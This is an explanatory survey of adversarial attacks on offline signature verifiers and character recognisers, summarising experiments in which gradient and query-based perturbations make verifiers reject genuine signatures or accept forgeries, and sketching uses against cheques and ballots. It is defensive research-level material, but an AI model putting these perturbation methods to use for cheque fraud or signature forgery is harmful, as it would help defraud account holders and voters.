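# Adversarial attacks on offline handwriting: signature verification and character recognition across languages

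## How offline handwriting systems work and what an adversarial example is

Offline handwriting reaches a computer as an image, such as a scan or photo of a cheque, a form or a mail ballot envelope. The image shows the ink but not how the pen moved. A tablet or digital pen records online handwriting as a time-ordered sequence of positions, sometimes with pressure. Yilmaz and Öztürk (2025) point out in *Vanilla Convolutional Neural Network Is All You Need* that this extra information makes forgeries easier to detect.

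Computers do two main jobs with such images. A signature verifier takes an image and a claimed identity and outputs "accept" or "reject". A character recogniser takes an image of a letter, digit or other sign and outputs one label from a fixed list. The two jobs differ in their classes and training data, which matters for attacks. A digit recogniser always has the same ten classes, and its developers can gather thousands of examples of each. A verifier gains a new class whenever a person enrols. It often has only about five of that person's genuine signatures to learn from (the reference signatures) and usually no forgeries of them.

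Both kinds of system make mistakes, both on unaltered images and on images that someone has altered on purpose. Researchers have known since about 2014 that changes a person barely notices can cause image-recognition networks to make errors. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2019) examined this problem for signatures. Its test system is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

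### From ink to a decision

A scanner or phone camera turns a signature on a cheque into a grid of grey levels between 0 and 255. Software places the signature on a blank canvas with its centre of mass in the middle, resizes the image to 150 by 220 pixels and inverts it, so that blank paper has the value 0 and ink has high values. Otsu's algorithm, a standard method for separating foreground from background, then picks a cut-off from the image's grey levels. Setting every pixel below the cut-off to 0 removes paper texture and faint smudges, while the ink keeps its shades of grey.

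The remaining 33,000 numbers are awkward to compare directly, since two genuine signatures by one person never line up pixel for pixel. A feature extractor, written $\phi$, therefore condenses the image $X$ into a shorter vector $\phi(X)$. Hafemann and colleagues tried two extractors. The first, completed local binary patterns (CLBP), was designed by hand. It compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and counts the resulting patterns, giving 200 numbers. The second was a convolutional neural network, which learns its own filters from example signatures and gives 2,048 numbers.

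A classifier turns the features into a score. Here it is a support vector machine (SVM), a method that looks for the boundary leaving the widest gap between two groups of vectors. In its linear form the score is

$$s(X) = \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\phi(X) + b,$$

where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$. The verifier accepts the signature if $s(X)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A recogniser has much the same front end but computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

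### Counting the errors

A false rejection is a genuine signature that the verifier rejects, and a false acceptance is a forgery that it accepts. Suppose a bank tests a verifier on 200 genuine signatures and 200 forgeries. With a low threshold, the verifier rejects 6 genuine signatures (3%) and accepts 30 forgeries (15%). With a high threshold, it rejects 28 genuine signatures (14%) and accepts 4 forgeries (2%). At a threshold in between, it makes 14 errors of each kind, and this shared rate of 7% is the equal error rate. Most papers use the equal error rate to compare systems.

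The error rate depends heavily on which forgeries go into the test. A random forgery is another person's own signature presented as the target's, and is usually easy to catch. A skilled forgery is a deliberate imitation by someone who has seen the real signature. Hafemann and colleagues tested skilled forgeries with five reference signatures per person and one threshold for everybody. They measured equal error rates between 5.2% and 12.0% for the learned features on four datasets, and between 19.6% and 28.0% for CLBP. Giving each person a separate threshold sometimes helped considerably, cutting the error of the learned features from 11.8% to 4.5% on one dataset.

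Newer systems have lower error rates. Yilmaz and Öztürk reached 1.12% on 300 writers with twelve references each, and they list a 2018 system at 0.41%. But they set their thresholds using the scores of the test signatures, which a bank would not have in advance, so 1.12% is closer to a best case than to what a bank should expect. The error rate also depends on the training data. When they trained a network of the same design only on computer-generated signatures and tested it on real ones, the equal error rate with five references and a common threshold was about 24%. All of these rates are for ordinary signatures and forgeries, and a verifier with a very low equal error rate can still fail on nearly every image that an attacker has altered.

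### Two designs, and two systems named SigNet

The system above is a writer-dependent verifier, meaning that each enrolled person has a separate SVM. Hafemann and colleagues trained each SVM with five of the person's genuine signatures as positive examples and five signatures from every other user as negative examples. Adding a new customer requires training another SVM, but this is quick with ready-made features.

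A pair verifier avoids the retraining by using one network for all writers. The network maps a questioned signature and a reference signature to two vectors and accepts the questioned signature if the vectors are close enough. *SigNet* (Dey et al., 2017) builds such a system from twin convolutional networks, an arrangement known as a Siamese network. It uses a contrastive loss in training, which pulls the vectors of two genuine signatures together and pushes those of a genuine signature and a forgery apart. However, according to Yilmaz and Öztürk, classifiers for individual writers have consistently beaten shared ones, and the Siamese network's accuracy drops a lot when the test signatures come from a different database than the training signatures.

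The convolutional network in the writer-dependent system is also called SigNet. It comes from an earlier paper by Hafemann and colleagues, *Learning Features for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). The network learned to classify signatures by writer. One version also learned to separate genuine signatures from skilled forgeries, using forgeries for a subset of writers. After training, the part that classifies writers is no longer needed, and the 2,048 values from a late layer serve as features for writers who were not in the training data. *An Investigation of Feature Selection and Transfer Learning* (2020) describes the aim as placing different writers in separate regions of the feature space.

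Both 2017 papers use the phrase "writer-independent", but they apply it to different parts of the system. Dey and colleagues share the whole verifier across writers, while Hafemann and colleagues share only the features and leave the final decision to a classifier trained for each person. Here, "SigNet features" always means the features of Hafemann and colleagues, and "Siamese SigNet" means the pair verifier of Dey and colleagues. An attack on SigNet features has to push an image across one person's trained boundary, whereas an attack on Siamese SigNet has to change the image's distance from a particular reference signature. A success rate against one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

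### The signature collections

Nearly all the experiments draw on a handful of datasets, and they are small by the standards of image recognition.

| Dataset | Signatures | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | Latin script | 55 |
| Brazilian PUC-PR | Latin script | 60 |
| MCYT-75 | Latin script | 75 |
| GPDS-960 | Latin script | 881 |
| BHSig260 | Bengali and Hindi | 260 (100 Bengali, 160 Hindi) |
| GPDS synthetic | computer-generated | 10,000 |

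GPDS-960 contains fewer than 960 writers, and papers often test on its first 160 or 300 writers and train on the others. The synthetic GPDS collection has 24 genuine signatures and 30 skilled forgeries for each invented writer. Difficulty varies between collections and between the two languages of BHSig260. A 2023 system that Yilmaz and Öztürk cite had an equal error rate of 8.1% on the Bengali signatures and 10.2% on the Hindi ones.

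### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake while a person would still judge it as before. If $X$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the change, the model receives $\tilde X = X + \delta$. In Hafemann and colleagues' experiments, one genuine signature scored 0.13 above the threshold before an attack and 0.79 below it afterwards, although the typical change per pixel was about 3.5 grey levels out of 255.

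An attacker can cause a verifier to make two kinds of error. A false-rejection attack alters a genuine signature so that the verifier rejects it, which could lock out a legitimate customer or let someone sign a cheque that will later fail. A false-acceptance attack, which is harder, alters a forgery so that the verifier accepts it. The attacker can start with a skilled forgery or a random one, which is a fluent, natural signature from the wrong person. Using a random forgery this way has no real counterpart in ordinary forgery. A clerk without a reference signature would see nothing wrong with the image.

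Hafemann and colleagues point out that an insider could alter the stored reference signatures instead of the image on the cheque, and that the references would still look genuine on inspection. Some verifiers update themselves with newly accepted signatures, so an attacker could feed them altered ones to prepare for a later intrusion.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is linear in the pixels themselves, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, with 33,000 pixels and weights of average size 0.001. Changing one pixel by one grey level moves the score by about 0.001, which is nothing. But an attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, up where $w_i$ is negative and down where it is positive. All the small effects then have the same sign, and the score falls by

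$$\sum_i |w_i| = 33{,}000 \times 0.001 = 33.$$

If the signature scored 5 points above the threshold, changing 5,000 well-chosen pixels by one grey level each is enough to remove that margin. Random noise of the same strength barely moves the score because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights are about equal in size, the typical shift is $0.001 \times \sqrt{33{,}000} \approx 0.18$ points. A deliberate change of the same strength moves the score about 180 times as far, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

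For small changes to the image, a neural network verifier's score often behaves approximately linearly, even though the network itself is not linear. Signature images limit the attacker because most pixels are blank paper with the value 0 and cannot go lower, so roughly half of the useful changes are unavailable.

### Measuring a change

An attack's perturbation budget limits the size of $\delta$, usually measured in one of two norms. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Raising all 33,000 pixels by one grey level gives an $L_2$ norm of about 182 and an $L_\infty$ norm of 1. Raising a single pixel by 182 levels gives the same $L_2$ norm, but an $L_\infty$ norm of 182. The first change is invisible, while the second looks like a speck of ink, so a budget in one norm can allow a change that a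 budget in the other rules out. Many papers divide the $L_2$ norm by the square root of the number of pixels to get the root mean square change per pixel (RMSE), which is 1 in both cases.

### The standard gradient attacks

For a network, the gradient takes the place of the weights $w_i$. It gives, for every pixel, how fast the model's loss $J$ (its measure of error on the correct answer $y$) rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient method takes a single step in that direction:

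$$\tilde X = X + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_X J(X,y)}{\lVert \nabla_X J(X,y)\rVert_2}.$$

The step has $L_2$ length $\epsilon$, and the attacker then clips the pixels to the range 0 to 255. The $L_\infty$ version uses only the signs, $\tilde X = X + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X,y))$, as in the linear example. Hafemann and colleagues set $\epsilon = 1000$ for the $L_2$ step, which is an RMSE of only 5.5 over 33,000 pixels. The average RMSE they measured on genuine signatures was lower, about 4, probably because clipping cancels any change that would push blank paper below 0.

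Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$X^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(X^{(k)} + \alpha\, g^{(k)}\big), \qquad X^{(0)} = X.$$

Here $g^{(k)}$ is the sign of the current gradient, or the gradient scaled to length 1 for an $L_2$ budget, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ replaces the image with the nearest one that is within the budget and has valid pixel values. Many implementations start from a random point inside the budget rather than from $X$. PGD is normally stronger than the single-step attack for the same budget because it can follow a curved loss where a single step overshoots.

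Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Instead of fixing the budget, their attack searches for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 + c\,f(X+\delta), \qquad f(X') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(X')_i - Z(X')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z(X')_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The term $f$ falls until class $t$ leads every other class by $\kappa$, after which only the size of the change matters. A binary search finds the smallest constant $c$ that still produces an error. To keep pixels (now scaled from 0 to 1) in range, the attack writes each new pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and optimises the free variable $w_i$.

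In 2019 tests on a system using SigNet features and a linear SVM, the fast gradient method caused genuine signatures to be rejected in 99.4% of cases, with an average RMSE of 4.0. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time, with a lower average RMSE of 1.35. But these images contained fractional grey levels, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Rounding them weakens such an attack, and correcting for this pixel by pixel takes extra computation.

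All three methods are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker uses the target model's parameters and gradients. They also need a gradient that exists and is informative, which CLBP features don't provide because they change in jumps and are flat in between. A black-box attack doesn't use the target's internals. The attacker either queries the system repeatedly and observes its outputs, or computes the change on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the target.

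### Signature checking in use

Software checks signature images on mail ballots in parts of the United States, and banks can use it on cheques. In Los Angeles County, officials review a ballot signature by hand when the machine finds no confident match, and contact the voter if they cannot verify it either, according to the Daily Bruin's *Los Angeles is counting ballots faster than ever* (2026). San Bernardino County also sends doubtful matches to trained staff, while in Orange County, LAist reports, people make all the comparisons. The California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* requires a manual comparison whenever software rejects a signature. Counties must contact the voter within 24 hours of a rejection, according to KPBS's *When a signature is a barrier, California offers voters a way through* (2026), and a voter who misses that notice can lose their vote. In Washington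 State, where county staff judge signatures, 373,868 ballots from 2020 to 2024, 1.6% of the total, had a missing or non-matching signature, according to *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026). Voters fixed roughly 60% of them, and the rest did not count. For cheques, FedPayments Improvement's *In-Clearing Check Fraud Prevention*, an undated Federal Reserve guide, describes software that estimates whether a signature is valid and analysts who examine suspicious items, but gives no figures on how many banks do this or how often they refuse a good cheque.

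None of these documents mentions an adversarial example, and Hafemann and colleagues attacked only verifiers they had trained themselves, using digital images from research datasets. These sources therefore don't show whether anyone has attacked a deployed system this way. A bank or county that accepted an altered forgery might never find out, and might not publish the case if it did. California's procedure would make a false-rejection attack less effective, because a person reviews the rejected signature, which should still look genuine to them. The rule on software doesn't require a person to review signatures that the machine has accepted.

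## Why rejecting a genuine signature is easier to cause than accepting a forgery

In 2019, Hafemann and colleagues tried four attacks on verifiers that use SigNet features, and each attack made the verifiers reject at least 98% of the genuine signatures. Only one of the four reliably made the verifiers accept forgeries, and it had to change a forgery two to five times as much as it changed a genuine signature.

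### Who would gain from each error

An attacker's options depend on which part of the system they can reach. The easiest part to reach is the image that the verifier receives. Without access to the bank's computers, an attacker can edit the photo of a cheque before a banking app sends it, or print a faint pattern over a signature on paper.

A false acceptance lets the attacker take money from someone else's account. A false rejection can serve an outsider who wants to lock customers out, but Hafemann and colleagues also describe a signer who wants to disown a signature. Suppose a buyer pays for a car with a cheque and has printed a faint adversarial pattern over the signature. The seller sees an ordinary signature and hands over the car. The bank's software then rejects the cheque, and the buyer can deny having signed it. People already disguise their own signatures by hand so that they can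 deny them later, but a faint pattern may be less likely than a clumsy disguise to make the seller suspicious.

Someone who deposits a forged cheque by app controls the photo and can edit its pixels directly. A signer who wants a genuine signature rejected controls only the paper, so they have to print the adversarial pattern on the cheque, which usually takes a larger change than a digital edit. False rejections may therefore be harder to profit from than false acceptances, even though they are easier to cause.

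Face recognition has the same two kinds of attack. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) calls them obfuscation, where attackers avoid a match with their own identity, and impersonation, where they seek a match with someone else's.

A poisoning attack corrupts what the system learns from, by altering the stored references or by feeding altered signatures to a verifier that updates itself. Either method would let the attacker or an accomplice get into someone else's account later. An insider could also add the accomplice's signature to the file, but anyone who looked at the file would notice. Hafemann and colleagues describe poisoning but tested only changes to the presented image, so their success rates don't apply to poisoning.

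### How the experiments worked

The signatures came from MCYT-75, CEDAR, the Brazilian PUC-PR collection and 160 writers of GPDS-960. Hafemann and colleagues enrolled about half of the writers in each dataset. They trained four verifiers for each enrolled writer, one for each pairing of SigNet or CLBP features with a linear or radial basis function (RBF) SVM. Each verifier used five reference signatures.

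The linear SVM divides the feature space with a flat boundary. The RBF version scores a signature by its closeness to training examples $x_i$:

$$s(X) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\big(-\gamma\,\lVert \phi(X) - x_i \rVert\big) + b.$$

Genuine examples have positive weights $\alpha_i$ and other people's signatures have negative ones, while $\gamma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. For signatures far from every example, the score is just $b$, so the verifier rejects such signatures if $b$ is below the threshold.

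For each writer, the team looked for one genuine signature, one random forgery and one skilled forgery that all four verifiers had judged correctly, so every successful attack caused a new error. The published percentages fit totals of 171 genuine signatures, 174 random forgeries and 173 skilled forgeries. Each image therefore changes the success rate by about 0.6 percentage points, and even with 0 successes in 174 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%.

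The attacker knew everything about the verifier and could run a copy of it. The Carlini-Wagner attack had to cross the threshold by a set margin ($\kappa = 1$), so its results slightly overstate the change needed to flip a decision. Neither this attack nor the fast gradient method works on CLBP, so the team added two attacks that don't need a gradient.

### Two attacks without gradients

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced an attack that uses only the model's final answer. It starts from an image that already gets the answer the attacker wants and moves towards the original, whereas most attacks start from the original and move away until the answer changes.

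To cause a false rejection, the attacker can start from an image of random noise, which the verifier rejects. Each round begins with a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the genuine signature the same. If the verifier still rejects the image, the attack takes a small step towards the genuine signature and queries the verifier again. It keeps the new image if the verifier rejects it, and otherwise tries another direction. The image gradually comes to resemble the genuine signature closely, but stays just on the rejected side of the decision boundary. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps stay on that side, the boundary is too curved for steps of that length, and the attack shortens them.

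In their 2019 runs, Hafemann and colleagues allowed at most 1,000 rounds. Brendel and colleagues used about 1.2 million predictions per image to converge against one photo classifier, although far fewer were enough to produce changes that were hard to see. The 2019 runs may therefore have stopped well before reaching the smallest change this method can find.

Simulated annealing starts from the original image and uses the verifier's score. At every step it adds Gaussian noise to all the pixels, with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, and clips the result to the valid range. It then computes an energy, which for a false rejection is

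$$E = s(X + \delta) + 0.001\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

The second term discourages large changes. The attack always keeps a step that lowers the energy. It also keeps about 95% of the steps that raise it at the start, and under 5% at the end, because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. The attack stops as soon as the verifier changes its decision, or after 1,000 steps. To cause a false acceptance, it tries to raise the score instead.

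### Success rates and sizes

The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on SigNet features, with the linear SVM first and the RBF version second.

| Attack | Genuine signature rejected | Skilled forgery accepted | Random forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient (one step) | 99.4 / 98.2 | 28.9 / 19.7 | 1.1 / 0.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 / 100 | 99.4 / 100 | 96.6 / 94.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 / 98.8 | 2.3 / 1.7 | 0 / 0 |
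| Decision-based | 100 / 100 | 3.5 / 1.7 | 0 / 0 |

The attacks in the first column differ mainly in how much they change the image. Hafemann shows one genuine signature after each of the four attacks in a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments. The signature started 0.13 above the threshold, and each attack moved it to between 0.62 and 0.79 below. The RMSE was 2.5 for Carlini-Wagner, 3.5 for the fast gradient method, 6.2 for the decision-based attack and 7.7 for annealing.

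For false acceptance, only Carlini-Wagner succeeds often enough for a fair comparison of sizes. This table gives its average RMSE against the linear SVM.

| Dataset | Genuine signature rejected | Skilled forgery accepted | Random forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 0.85 | 2.16 | 3.38 |
| Brazilian PUC-PR | 1.03 | 2.01 | 4.63 |
| GPDS-160 | 1.30 | 3.54 | 6.78 |
| MCYT-75 | 2.08 | 4.13 | 7.78 |
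| All four | 1.35 | 3.19 | 6.07 |

With the RBF kernel, the overall average change needed is 1.40 to get a genuine signature rejected, 3.62 to get a skilled forgery accepted and 6.55 to get a random forgery accepted. These sizes vary a lot between datasets. For example, causing a rejection on MCYT-75 takes about as large a change as getting a skilled forgery accepted on CEDAR. The ratios vary less. A skilled forgery needs 2 to 2.7 times the change that a genuine signature needs, and a random forgery needs 3.7 to 5.2 times.

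Hafemann and colleagues also attacked a second network of the same design, trained on 264 writers instead of 531. The one-step attack succeeded somewhat more often on this network, with 34 to 41% of skilled forgeries and 2 to 3% of random ones, but the order of difficulty was the same and the Carlini-Wagner perturbations were nearly identical in size. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be specific to one trained network.

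The perturbation sizes for the few successful gradient-free false acceptances are misleading because the averages include only successes. The decision-based attack has an average RMSE of only 1.2 to 1.3 on skilled forgeries, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for false rejection, but the lower averages come from three to six forgeries that were probably already close to the threshold.

### What a success rate of zero means here

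The decision-based attack's zeros probably result from its starting point. To cause a false acceptance, the attack must begin with an image that the verifier accepts as the target's signature. Brendel and colleagues started their targeted attacks from a real example of the target class. Hafemann and colleagues used the software library Foolbox. According to its documentation, *Decision-based attacks*, the library's default is to blend the original image with random noise until the model gives the wrong answer. This works well for getting a genuine signature rejected but poorly for getting a forgery accepted.

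The 2019 paper describes both ways of starting the attack but doesn't specify which one the experiments used. Once the attack has an image that the verifier accepts, it always keeps one, so a run that began with an accepted genuine signature could not have failed. Only the remaining distance would have been uncertain. Almost every run failed, so the attack must usually have started without an accepted image.

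This flaw has limited practical importance, because an attacker who already has an image that the verifier accepts could simply present it. The decision-based attack would be worth the trouble only if something prevented that, for example if the bank compared new cheques with old ones to catch copies. For an attacker without such an image, the zeros are a reasonable guide to what this method can do.

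Low success rates with one attack are a poor guide to what a better method could do. *Breaking High Confidence*, a 2026 paper on face recognition, used reconstructed faces to test impersonation on Amazon's face comparison service at a strict threshold of 99. A baseline attack succeeded at most 0.60% of the time, and an improved one up to 63.50%. On SigNet features, the difference between methods is even larger, from 0% with annealing to about 95% with Carlini-Wagner, although Carlini-Wagner also has access to the gradient.

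### The geometric explanation, premise by premise

A natural explanation of the asymmetry assumes that the verifier accepts only a small region of all possible images as a given person's signature, that almost any sufficiently large step from inside this region leads out, and that very few directions from outside lead in. If so, random changes should cause many false rejections and hardly any false acceptances, while an attack that follows the gradient should cause both but need a larger change to cause a false acceptance. The results on SigNet features fit these predictions well, though the assumptions are less secure than the fit suggests.

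Rejection is easier to cause when the verifier accepts only a small region of feature space, and the size of that region depends on the classifier. A linear SVM accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, including regions where nobody's signature lies. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) measured how large such regions are for face, voice, gait and touch-screen systems by submitting random feature vectors. With faces, linear SVMs accepted 15% of the vectors and RBF SVMs only 1%. With voices, the figures were 8% and close to 0. One type of face verifier accepted 78% even though its equal error rate was 3%. These regions can be large because training penalises a classifier only for mistakes on real examples, not for accepting regions that contain none.

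Zhao and colleagues didn't test signatures, but the CLBP results in the 2019 paper show a similar contrast. With the RBF kernel, both gradient-free attacks caused a false rejection every time and never a false acceptance. Most of this asymmetry disappeared with the linear SVM, where false rejection succeeded in 63% of cases with annealing and 81% with the decision-based attack, and false acceptance succeeded in 37 to 46%. On three of the four datasets, each attack also had exactly the same success rate from random forgeries as from skilled ones. This suggests that success didn't depend on how good the forgery was, possibly because noise itself falls on the accepted side of a linear boundary for some writers.

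On SigNet features, however, neither gradient-free attack made the linear SVM accept a single random forgery. The SVM's accepted region in feature space may well be large, but noisy signature images apparently don't map into it. An attacker needs the verifier to accept an image near the starting image, and the region's volume is a poor guide to whether it will. Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the other direction, with the RBF face verifiers accepting 1% of random feature vectors but 9% of random images.

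If a verifier's score changes in proportion to each pixel, then for every change that lowers the score, the opposite change raises it by the same amount. Half of all directions would therefore lead towards rejection and half towards acceptance, and random noise would mostly cancel out. A linear score therefore can't explain why almost any direction would lead to rejection, so that asymmetry must have another source.

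In its early steps, annealing keeps nearly every change, so it mostly adds noise. About ten steps would be enough to reach the average RMSE of 5 to 6 at which genuine signatures were rejected. The noise doesn't cancel out on blank paper, because those pixels start at 0 and can only get greyer. SigNet learned from signatures on perfectly clean backgrounds, so a signature on a grey background is unlike anything in its training data. This would explain why the same treatment causes genuine signatures to be rejected but almost never causes forgeries to be accepted. It is also consistent with the paper's finding that removing the background again after the attack undid nearly all of these false rejections.

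Few directions of change will get a forgery accepted. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded with about 95 to 97% of random forgeries and all but one of the skilled ones. All its failures with random forgeries were on GPDS-160. Almost any signature can therefore be altered to pass as almost any other person's, but it is hard to find the right change and keep it small.

The fast gradient method shows both difficulties. After clipping, its single step had an RMSE of about 4, while Carlini-Wagner needed about 6 on average to get a random forgery accepted, so in many cases the step was probably too short whatever its direction. But on CEDAR, Carlini-Wagner needed only 3.4, and the fast gradient method still failed on all 27 random forgeries. The gradient at the starting image probably gave a poor direction for the full step, which an iterative attack can correct as it goes.

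How much easier false rejection is therefore depends on the attacker's access and on how much the image may be changed. On SigNet features, false acceptance was nearly impossible without gradients or an accepted image to start from. With full access and no limit on the change, the two attacks have almost the same success rate. With full access and a tight limit, false rejection is clearly easier, because the changes that make a verifier accept a forgery are more likely to be visible. Hafemann and colleagues noticed distinguishable noise particularly in these altered forgeries, and their example of an altered random forgery has an RMSE of 10.3.

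The averages don't show whether forgeries need larger changes because their scores start further from the threshold or because their scores respond less to each change in the pixels. A list of scores before each attack would help separate these explanations. The distance also depends on where a bank sets the threshold. These experiments set it at the equal error rate. A bank that raised it to keep out more forgeries would bring it closer to the scores of genuine signatures, making false rejections even easier to cause.

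### The same comparison for object classifiers

Photo classifiers have a similar asymmetry. An untargeted attack only has to make the classifier give any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a chosen one, such as "bus" for a photo of a cat. False rejection resembles the untargeted case, since the image only has to stop matching one person's signature, and false acceptance resembles the targeted case.

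Brendel and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on three kinds of images. They report the median squared change, so the ratios here use its square root to be comparable with RMSE. A targeted attack needed 1.5 times the change of an untargeted one on MNIST (handwritten digits), 2.0 times on CIFAR-10 (small photos) and 3.2 times on VGG-19, a network for larger photos. The overall ratios for signatures are 2.4 to 2.6 with skilled forgeries, well within this range, and 4.5 to 4.7 with random forgeries, above it. Skilled forgeries already resemble the target's signature, whereas most targeted attacks on photos start with an image that doesn't resemble the target class, so signatures still seem to be the harder case.

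Targeted attacks also succeed less often when the budget is fixed. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) found that a ten-step PGD attack on defended object classifiers was less effective when it aimed at a particular class.

Making a verifier accept a forgery probably takes roughly three to six times as large a change per pixel as a targeted attack on a photo. Hafemann and colleagues conclude that attacks on signatures need changes about three orders of magnitude larger, citing an RMSE of 0.004 for targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet, a large photo collection. But the Carlini-Wagner attack works with pixel values from 0 to 1, while the signature results use 0 to 255. If the ImageNet figure is on the smaller scale, as seems likely, it corresponds to about one grey level on the 0 to 255 scale.

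## Attacks on verifiers that compare two signatures

The 2019 experiments didn't cover verifiers that compare a signature directly with a reference, such as Siamese SigNet. In *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method on Contrastive Loss*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) made Siamese SigNet accept nearly every forgery from one dataset. None of the six standard attacks they also tested, including Carlini-Wagner, got a forgery accepted. Their own attack's success is believable, but the standard attacks probably failed more because of how the team ran them than because of the verifier's robustness.

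### From distance to decision

Siamese SigNet maps each signature to 128 numbers, called its embedding. The distance $D$ between two signatures is the ordinary straight-line distance between their embeddings. For training, Dey and colleagues paired up each writer's 24 genuine signatures in all 276 possible ways, and drew another 276 pairs of a genuine signature and a forgery. Leaving out two constant weights, the contrastive loss in *SigNet* is

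$$L = (1-y)\,D^2 + y\,\max(0,\ m-D)^2,$$

where $y$ is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a non-matching one, and the margin $m$ is 1. A matching pair costs $D^2$, so training keeps pulling its two embeddings together. A forgery at distance 0.4 from the genuine signature costs $(1-0.4)^2 = 0.36$, and training pushes it away. At distance 1.2 it costs nothing, and training leaves it where it is.

The verifier then needs a threshold $\tau$ on the distance, usually the value that gives the highest accuracy when matching and non-matching pairs are weighted equally. When Guo and colleagues trained the network, they got $\tau = 0.0314$ for CEDAR and 0.03 for the Bengali signatures in BHSig260. They probably kept the margin of 1, in which case training is meant to push forgeries about thirty times as far from the reference as the threshold. Because the accepted region is so small, the geometric explanation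 of why false rejections are easier to cause fits this verifier better than it fits a linear SVM.

### Training the forgery instead of the network

The attacker in the 2024 paper has the network's weights and a clear image of a genuine signature by the target. The attack starts from a skilled forgery and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent to minimise a weighted sum of four losses, while the network stays frozen.

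The attack loss pulls the forgery's embedding towards that of the genuine signature:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \begin{cases} D/\tau & \text{if } D > \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On CEDAR, where the threshold $\tau$ is 0.0314, a forgery at distance 0.10 has an attack loss of $0.10/0.0314 \approx 3.18$. A forgery at distance 0.03 is inside the threshold, so its loss is 0. Outside the threshold, the slope of the loss with respect to distance stays at $1/\tau$, about 32, even as the forgery gets closer.

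The difference loss is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and keeps the image near the original forgery.

The style loss comes from neural style transfer, a technique for repainting a photo in the manner of, say, Van Gogh. A layer of the network produces $N$ feature maps, each recording how strongly one filter responds at each of $M$ positions. The Gram matrix stores, for every two maps, the average product of their values:

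$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

Suppose one filter responds to thick ink and another to right-leaning strokes, and both have the values (1, 0, 1, 0) at four positions. Their entry in the Gram matrix, the average product of their values, is 0.5 because the thick strokes are also the leaning ones. If the second filter's values were (0, 1, 0, 1), the entry would be 0, even though each filter would respond just as often. The average discards where on the signature the filters respond together, so the matrix describes a manner of writing more than particular letters. The style loss is the scaled sum of squared differences between the Gram matrices of the altered forgery and the genuine signature.

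Finally, the total variation loss adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. A lone pixel of brightness 0.2 on blank paper differs from its four neighbours and adds $4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$ to the loss. In a uniform ten-by-ten patch of such pixels, only the outer edges count, so each pixel adds a tenth as much on average.

In each of the 50 rounds, the attack passes the current image through the network, computes the four losses and updates the pixels with Adam, a standard optimiser. The printed pseudocode passes the original forgery through the network every time, which must be a mistake, because the attack loss would then never change. Once the image is inside the threshold, the attack loss switches off and the difference loss starts pulling the image back towards the original forgery, so the image may end up moving back and forth across the threshold.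 The pseudocode returns the image it has after round 50, so some failures could be images that had crossed the threshold earlier and then moved back.

### How often it worked

Guo and colleagues attacked only forged pairs that the verifier had correctly rejected. The table gives the percentage that it accepted afterwards.

| Version | CEDAR | BHSig260 Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 99.71 | 82.93 |
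| Without style transfer | 92.32 | 65.02 |
| Full attack, after adversarial training | 93.70 | 51.80 |

The 99.71% on CEDAR corresponds to all but 4 of 1,380 pairs. The split that Dey and colleagues used leaves only five writers for testing, and at 276 pairs each they account for all 1,380. With 24 forgeries per writer, those pairs contain at most 120 different forgeries. The result is strong for these five writers but could easily differ for others.

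The Bengali test has 9,433 pairs. If it used the 2017 split of 50 test writers, there would be 13,800 forged pairs in all, and the verifier must have accepted about 32% of them before any attack. The exact share is uncertain because the paper gives the Bengali set 160 writers, which is the number of Hindi writers in BHSig260, but the verifier seems to have been poor even without an attack.

Adversarial training means adding attacked images to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Here the training data was 70% normal and 30% attacked samples. This reduced the attack's success rate by 6 percentage points on CEDAR and 31 on the Bengali signatures. The paper doesn't give the retrained network's accuracy on ordinary signatures, so we don't know whether the defense reduced it. It's also unclear whether the team computed new attacks against the retrained network.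 If they reused the old images, a new attack would probably have a success rate above 51.80%.

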